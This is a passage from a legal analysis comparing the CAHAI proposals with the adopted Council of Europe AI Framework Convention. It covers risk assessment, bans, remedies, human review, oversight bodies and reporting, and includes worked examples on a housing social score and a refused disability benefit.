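In 2022 the Chair wanted the methodology to "guarantee a uniform approach across countries". The Council of Europe's 2026 edition describes HUDERIA as one of many tools that may help, and says it is neither mandatory nor an aid to interpreting the treaty. Ignoring HUDERIA therefore does not breach the treaty, and critics cannot easily cite it to show what Article 16 requires.

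On 16 June 2025 the Council of Europe launched a HUDERIA Academy and an online platform to help people apply HUDERIA, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA methodology for risk and impact assessment*. The Council published the guidance as a book in April 2026. These steps make HUDERIA easier to learn and use, but they are not evidence that governments have changed or stopped any AI project because of it.

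### Moratoria and bans

CAHAI asked for a treaty that provided for "the possibility" of a full or partial moratorium or ban on systems posing an unacceptable risk. It wanted the same possibility considered for research on some systems. It said particular attention might be needed for social scoring that determines access to essential services, and for some uses of biometrics (measurements of the body or behaviour), especially if they lead to mass surveillance. It allowed for legitimate exceptions and did not propose a fixed list of bans.

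CAHAI also proposed limiting bans to cases where there was an objective basis for finding the risk unacceptable and no other feasible and equally efficient way to reduce it. Review procedures would make it possible to lift a ban if the risk fell.

The zero draft kept most of these conditions for future bans, but it also banned three practices outright:

- the use of AI by public authorities to identify or categorise people, or infer their emotions, from biometrics;
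- certain kinds of social scoring, by anyone;
- any other use by public authorities that was incompatible with the core values of democratic societies, had no legitimate aim and was unnecessary.

The biometric ban covered much more than mass surveillance. Read literally, it would have stopped the police from using AI to match a fingerprint from a crime scene, and the article contained no exceptions.

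The Council of Europe's compilation shows that governments disagreed about the list of banned practices. Japan called the articles on bans "too ambitious" and doubted they were feasible. Malta objected that the draft would ban the use of AI in an activity rather than the activity itself. Sweden noted that the draft commentary described the listed practices only as examples, and asked how CAI would choose the final ones. Türkiye wanted more detail and urged CAI to draw on CAHAI's work on risk levels and bans. Microsoft proposed strict safeguards for police use of facial recognition.

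At the September meeting delegations also questioned the boundary between "significant" and "unacceptable" risk. The secretariat's report of the presentation there refers to the need to respect States' "margin of appreciation", or latitude, on such sensitive questions. The list was gone by January, when the Chair issued the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The objections probably contributed to this, although the draft does not give a reason. The wording then changed twice more:

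| Text | What Parties would have to do | Fixed list of bans? |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 elements | Provide for the possibility of a ban where the risk is unacceptable | No |
| Zero draft, June 2022 | Provide for that possibility, and ban the listed practices | Yes |
| Revised zero draft, January 2023 | Provide for the possibility of a ban where a domestic authority considers it appropriate and necessary | No |
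| July and December 2023 drafts | Take any measures required to "put in place mechanisms" for a ban or other appropriate measures | No |
| Article 16(4), 2024 | "Assess the need" for a ban or other appropriate measures | No |

The Council of Europe's July 2023 draft would have required governments without a working procedure for bans to create one. The final article requires each Party only to assess uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The explanatory report confirms that each Party decides both what is incompatible and whether to ban it, but does not explain why the final text drops the duty to create a procedure.

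Article 16(4) therefore adds little for a government that already takes its human rights obligations seriously, because it has to act anyway if it believes that a use of AI violates them. The article may still be useful to a parliament or campaign group. If a government has condemned a practice abroad, they can ask whether it has considered banning that practice at home.

The explanatory report keeps CAHAI's conditions for bans in a weaker form and omits the "objective basis" condition. A Party should consider a ban only if it judges the risk unacceptable, and "may" examine whether other measures could reduce it. Bans should come with review procedures, and the drafters also note the importance of public consultation. Moving these conditions out of the treaty gives governments more freedom to impose bans, while the weaker duty also makes it easier for them to do nothing.

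The convention dropped the possibility of banning research. Article 16(4) refers only to "uses" of AI, and the treaty also exempts much research. A Party can still ban a line of research under its own law, since Article 22 allows wider protection than the treaty requires.

### A social score under each scheme

Suppose a city wants to use an AI score to rank 20,000 applicants for public housing. The score combines housing need with unpaid fines, social media posts and complaints from neighbours.

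Under CAHAI's scheme, the initial review would probably find clear signs of risk, because a public authority is using the score to control access to an essential service for vulnerable people. The full HUDERIA would identify threats to privacy, equality and free expression, since applicants may stop posting opinions that could lose them a home. If the score wrongly ranks 1% of applicants, the errors affect 200 households, and some may spend months without housing. Assessors would then establish the responsibilities of the city and its supplier, and look for ways to reduce the harm.

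If the city agreed to rank people by housing need alone, the system could remain in the high-risk class and go ahead with safeguards. If the city insisted on using the other data and no equally efficient safeguard was feasible, the authorities could class the score as an unacceptable risk and ban it. Using an approved score later to allocate school places would need a new assessment.

The zero draft would probably have banned the original score without any of these steps. It prohibited scoring that put people at a disadvantage in one area of life because of data from an unrelated one, and social media posts are largely unrelated to housing.

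Under the adopted treaty, the result depends on the State. The city is a public authority, so the State must have measures to identify and reduce the score's risks. If national law treats housing allocation as high-risk, the assessment could be much like CAHAI's. If the law's categories omit housing, the score might not be assessed individually, although the State would have to explain how its other measures dealt with the risk. An assessor might also count faster allocation as a benefit.

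Article 16(4) applies only if the State considers this kind of scoring incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The State must then assess the need for a ban, but it could decide to prohibit only the use of social media data. Another Party could find the same score acceptable and not consider a ban. Neither State would breach Article 16(4), though a court could still find that the score violated an applicant's rights. If a private landlord used the score, the State's duties would also depend on how it had chosen to deal with companies. In EU countries, the AI Act already prohibits some forms of social scoring, so the city would have to check that law first.

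## Remedies, individual rights and supervision

A person can challenge a decision made with AI only if they know that AI was involved and have somewhere to complain. CAHAI wanted individuals to have some rights for this purpose. The treaty instead places duties on States, and several of those duties depend on law that already binds each State.

### Direct rights or duties on States

In its 2021 proposals, CAHAI favoured combining direct rights with duties on States "where feasible and necessary", so that States would apply the treaty more uniformly. But it warned against duplicating or fragmenting existing human rights law, and wanted the treaty to tailor rights to AI only if careful examination showed that existing standards could not sufficiently protect people.

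According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the treaty is intended to make existing human rights obligations effective when States and others use AI, not to create "new human rights or human rights obligations". CAHAI's warning about duplication partly supports this approach. However, CAHAI had already done part of the examination it called for, and found in the feasibility study that existing law did not adequately secure transparency or human oversight.

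One of the study's examples was Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty. It protects people from significant decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and don't take their views into account. This protection is little help when an official decides a case on a machine's recommendation, and it does not apply if the system has not processed the affected person's data. CAHAI therefore had grounds under its own test to propose some new rights.

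### Five safeguards compared

| Safeguard | 2021 elements | Adopted treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Effective remedy | A right, before a national authority | Required for human rights violations, with two qualifiers |
| Knowing that AI informed a decision | A right | Information for affected people "where appropriate and applicable" |
| Knowing that one is dealing with a machine | A right | Parties "seek to ensure" notice, as the context requires |
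| Choosing a human instead | A right | Absent |
| Human review of public-sector decisions | A right | Absent; an example in the explanatory report |

National law would have set out how people exercised the rights CAHAI proposed, and could have made exceptions that were necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The Council of Europe's zero draft had a similar test for restrictions, but Articles 14 and 15 of the final treaty do not. When the treaty requires something only "where appropriate", a State does not have to show that withholding it was necessary, unless other human rights law requires it to.

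Article 14(1) of the adopted convention requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations resulting from AI. CAHAI's proposal also covered decisions affecting people's legal rights and "other significant interests", so it would have applied to some errors that violate no human right. Under the article's first qualifier, a Party owes remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations", so a State bound by fewer human rights treaties may owe less.

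The second qualifier is that a Party's measures must be "consistent with its domestic legal system". According to the explanatory report, the treaty's references to domestic law apply only where domestic law protects human rights better than international law does. This counts against reading the qualifier as permission for a government to offer only the remedies it already has.

The treaty has no separate right to know that AI informed a decision. The explanatory report acknowledges that people may never learn that an AI system has affected their rights. Its commentary on Article 8 says that transparency should include informing people about the level of automation behind consequential decisions. A Party that follows this advice would come close to CAHAI's proposal.

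The convention keeps a weaker version of the requirement to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The Council of Europe's July 2023 draft still called this notice a right, except where the use of AI was obvious. Article 15(2) only requires Parties to "seek to ensure" notice. According to the explanatory report, notice is expected for chatbots on government websites, but not where the use of AI is obvious or where notice would defeat the purpose of a police operation. The exception for obvious uses is close to CAHAI's view, since its feasibility study was most concerned with situations where people might be confused. The July draft still included the option of dealing with a human instead, "where appropriate", but this had been removed by December.

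### How human review disappeared

The zero draft went further than CAHAI by extending the right to human review to decisions by companies. The Chair's next text, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), kept the right for decisions affecting human rights. In July the Chair replaced it with "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" under existing law. The Council of Europe's December 2023 draft had an opening clause recognising the importance of human review, with "oversight" as a bracketed alternative. The final Article 15(1) omits this clause.

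Human review now appears only as an example in the explanatory report, which states that effective guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", including review before or after a decision. Under the report, the people responsible for this oversight should have the necessary competence, training and authority. CAHAI also wanted them to have enough time and to be free of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

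Neither the published drafts nor the explanatory report explains why the right was dropped. The Chair marked the July wording as a proposal that CAI had not yet discussed, so it is unclear whether any delegation had asked for the change. CAI's instruction to focus on general common principles may have made a specific right harder to defend, but this is an inference.

### When a person can contest a decision

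The duty to document AI systems and share information about them covers only systems with the potential to "significantly affect human rights", and Article 15(1) has a similar threshold. The information must be enough for people to contest a decision that a system made or "substantially informed". According to the explanatory report, each Party decides, consistently with human rights law, whether an effect is significant and what "substantially informed" means.

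CAHAI had also used thresholds. The feasibility study referred to decisions "solely or significantly informed" by AI, although the 2021 elements covered decisions that AI merely informed. The Chair introduced "substantially informs" in the first draft. The weakness of the final text is that the State that defines the threshold may also be the one that must hand over the information. A court could reject a definition that defeated the article's purpose, but the person affected would first have to know enough to bring a case.

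Once a case meets the thresholds, Article 14(2) requires parties to ensure that relevant information about the system and its use is documented and available to authorised bodies. Affected people must be able to use that information to contest the decision and, where relevant and appropriate, the use of the system itself. They must also have "an effective possibility" of complaining to a competent authority. Negotiators strengthened the text by adding this complaint route, which first appeared, in brackets, in December 2023. According to the explanatory report, public interest organisations may also be able to complain if national law allows it.

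The report describes the duties in Article 14 as "specific new obligations", so the treaty can add to States' obligations even though it creates no new human rights. Article 14(2) omits the qualifiers in Article 14(1), although a Party could argue that they still apply because the second paragraph exists to support the first. The report permits exceptions for public order, security and other important public interests, as existing human rights treaties do.

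### Whistle-blowers, liability and audits

CAHAI wanted the treaty to protect whistle-blowers who report AI systems that could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law, within legitimate limits on disclosure. The Chair left this out of the zero draft, and it was still missing in July 2023. The December draft contained a bracketed article requiring "appropriate measures" to protect whistle-blowers, but the adopted treaty has no such article. The explanatory report suggests protecting internal whistle-blowers from retaliation as "one option, in some cases" and refers to an existing Council of Europe recommendation. The public documents do not record who proposed or opposed the article.

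CAHAI asked for much less on civil liability, which determines who pays compensation for harm. It expected national law to cover most issues and proposed only to examine more closely whether Parties needed a common basic approach. The first two drafts required "legal liability" for unlawful harm. The July draft dropped these words, and Article 9 now requires "accountability and responsibility" for adverse impacts. The explanatory report mentions civil and criminal liability among the ways to achieve this. The treaty therefore sets no common approach, and each Party keeps its own liability rules, as CAHAI had expected.

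The feasibility study had also raised the question of who bears the burden of proving that a system did or did not cause harm. CAHAI left this out of its 2021 elements, and none of the published drafts included it. National law therefore determines how much a claimant has to prove, which can matter a great deal when the company or authority holds the technical records.

The treaty kept some of CAHAI's ideas on audits. In its feasibility study, CAHAI wrote that public authorities must be able to audit AI systems when there were sound indications of non-compliance, and it made no exception for private systems. Audits were to cover the data as well as the algorithms. In 2021 CAHAI still wanted the treaty to provide for "auditability", but its more detailed proposals applied only to the public sector and could be non-binding. They included regular independent audits with published results, and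 public registers of the AI systems that authorities use.

"Auditability" stayed in the drafts until January 2023 but was gone by July, again without a published reason. Article 8 requires "transparency and oversight", and the explanatory report describes audits as one possible tool for this. The report also suggests that testing under Article 16 may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. National law can give an authority the power to inspect a company's system, but the treaty does not expressly require this. It does not require public registers either.

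### National supervision and co-operation

CAHAI proposed that the treaty require measures to ensure compliance, and that governments consider including provisions on national supervisory authorities. These would be independent, with defined powers, expertise and enough staff. The Chair's first two drafts provided for such authorities, in particular to supervise risk assessments. In July 2023 "authorities" became "mechanisms", but their task expanded to cover all the treaty's obligations.

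Article 26 keeps this broader task. It requires at least one effective mechanism that works independently and impartially and has the necessary powers, expertise and resources. A Party may use existing bodies, such as a data protection authority. The explanatory report also accepts oversight functions inside a government body, provided they are sufficiently distant from the people they oversee. These options make the article cheap to implement, but a unit inside a ministry may find it hard to criticise the ministry's own software.

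Article 26 still applies to a Party that chooses "other appropriate measures" for companies, because that choice concerns only Chapters II to VI. The Party's oversight mechanism must still oversee how the State meets its duty to address private-sector risks.

CAHAI also wanted mutual legal assistance, in which one State helps another obtain evidence or enforce its law. None of the published drafts explicitly provided for it. The zero draft required Parties to exchange information regularly about AI systems they considered significantly risky. Article 25 of the adopted convention requires them to exchange relevant information "as appropriate", including about risks from research and the private sector. A regulator that needs evidence held on a supplier's servers abroad can ask for co-operation under this article, but it may need another treaty to compel disclosure.

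### What the Conference of the Parties can do

CAHAI's "committee of the parties" became the Conference of the Parties, in which every Party has representatives. It can discuss problems with the treaty, examine the effects of Parties' declarations, hold public hearings and recommend how to interpret an article, such as by suggesting a common meaning for "substantially informed". Its recommendations are not binding, but according to the explanatory report, Parties should take them into account in good faith. It can also propose amendments, which the Committee of Ministers must approve and every Party must then accept.

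The treaty does not give the Conference power to hear complaints from individuals, investigate a Party or order it to change its law. The Conference has no fixed schedule. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes it when necessary, and must do so if a majority of Parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. If two Parties disagree about the treaty, the Conference can help them reach a friendly settlement. The final text lets the two Parties choose the peaceful means of settling their dispute. The zero draft also mentioned arbitration and the International Court of Justice, but only if both sides agreed, so little was lost by dropping them.

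These limits are consistent with CAHAI's advice. It had asked for a body to "support the implementation" of the treaty, based on the standard provisions in other Council of Europe treaties, and had not proposed an international complaints procedure.

Negotiators added a reporting duty after December 2023. Article 24 requires each Party to report to the Conference within two years of becoming a Party, and periodically after that, on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and addresses risks from companies. Governments write these reports themselves, and the article does not require them to be published or independently checked. The treaty was not yet in force in June 2025, so no first report can be due before June 2027. As of December 2026, there is no completed reporting cycle from which to judge whether this supervision works.

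### A refused benefit

Suppose a woman applies for a disability benefit. An AI system gives her claim a low score, and an official refuses it without mentioning the score. The official handles one claim every six minutes and almost always follows the system.

Under CAHAI's proposals, the authority would have to tell her that AI had informed the refusal and give her meaningful information about its role. She could ask for a person to review the decision and could take the case to a national authority or court. The State could limit these safeguards only on legitimate grounds. A second official with six minutes and no real freedom to reject the score would not be an adequate reviewer by the feasibility study's standards. But CAHAI left rules specific to social benefits to other instruments, and national law would still set deadlines and procedures.

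The treaty also applies, because the benefits office is a public authority. The State must first decide whether the system could significantly affect human rights. A significant effect is easy to accept if claimants depend on the benefit for food or care, but a government might dispute it for a small supplement. The State must then decide whether the score substantially informed the refusal. That would be difficult to deny if the official follows nearly every score. The State would have a better case for denying it if the official had studied the medical evidence and reached a decision before looking at the score.

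If both thresholds are met, she must have a way to complain and enough information to contest the refusal. She must also have effective procedural guarantees, but the State could offer a tribunal hearing without also giving her a right to have a person at the benefits office review the refusal. The duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine would not help her if she had dealt only with the official, though it probably would if she had applied through a chatbot.

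If the State decides that the score was only a minor factor, she may never learn about it. She could still argue in an ordinary benefits appeal, where national law provides one, that the medical evidence supports her claim, but she would not know to ask whether the system had misread that evidence. If the national courts and oversight body also failed her, she could not take her case to the Conference of the Parties. In a Council of Europe member State, she might be able to go to the European Court of Human Rights, but she would have to rely on the European Convention on Human Rights rather than the AI treaty.
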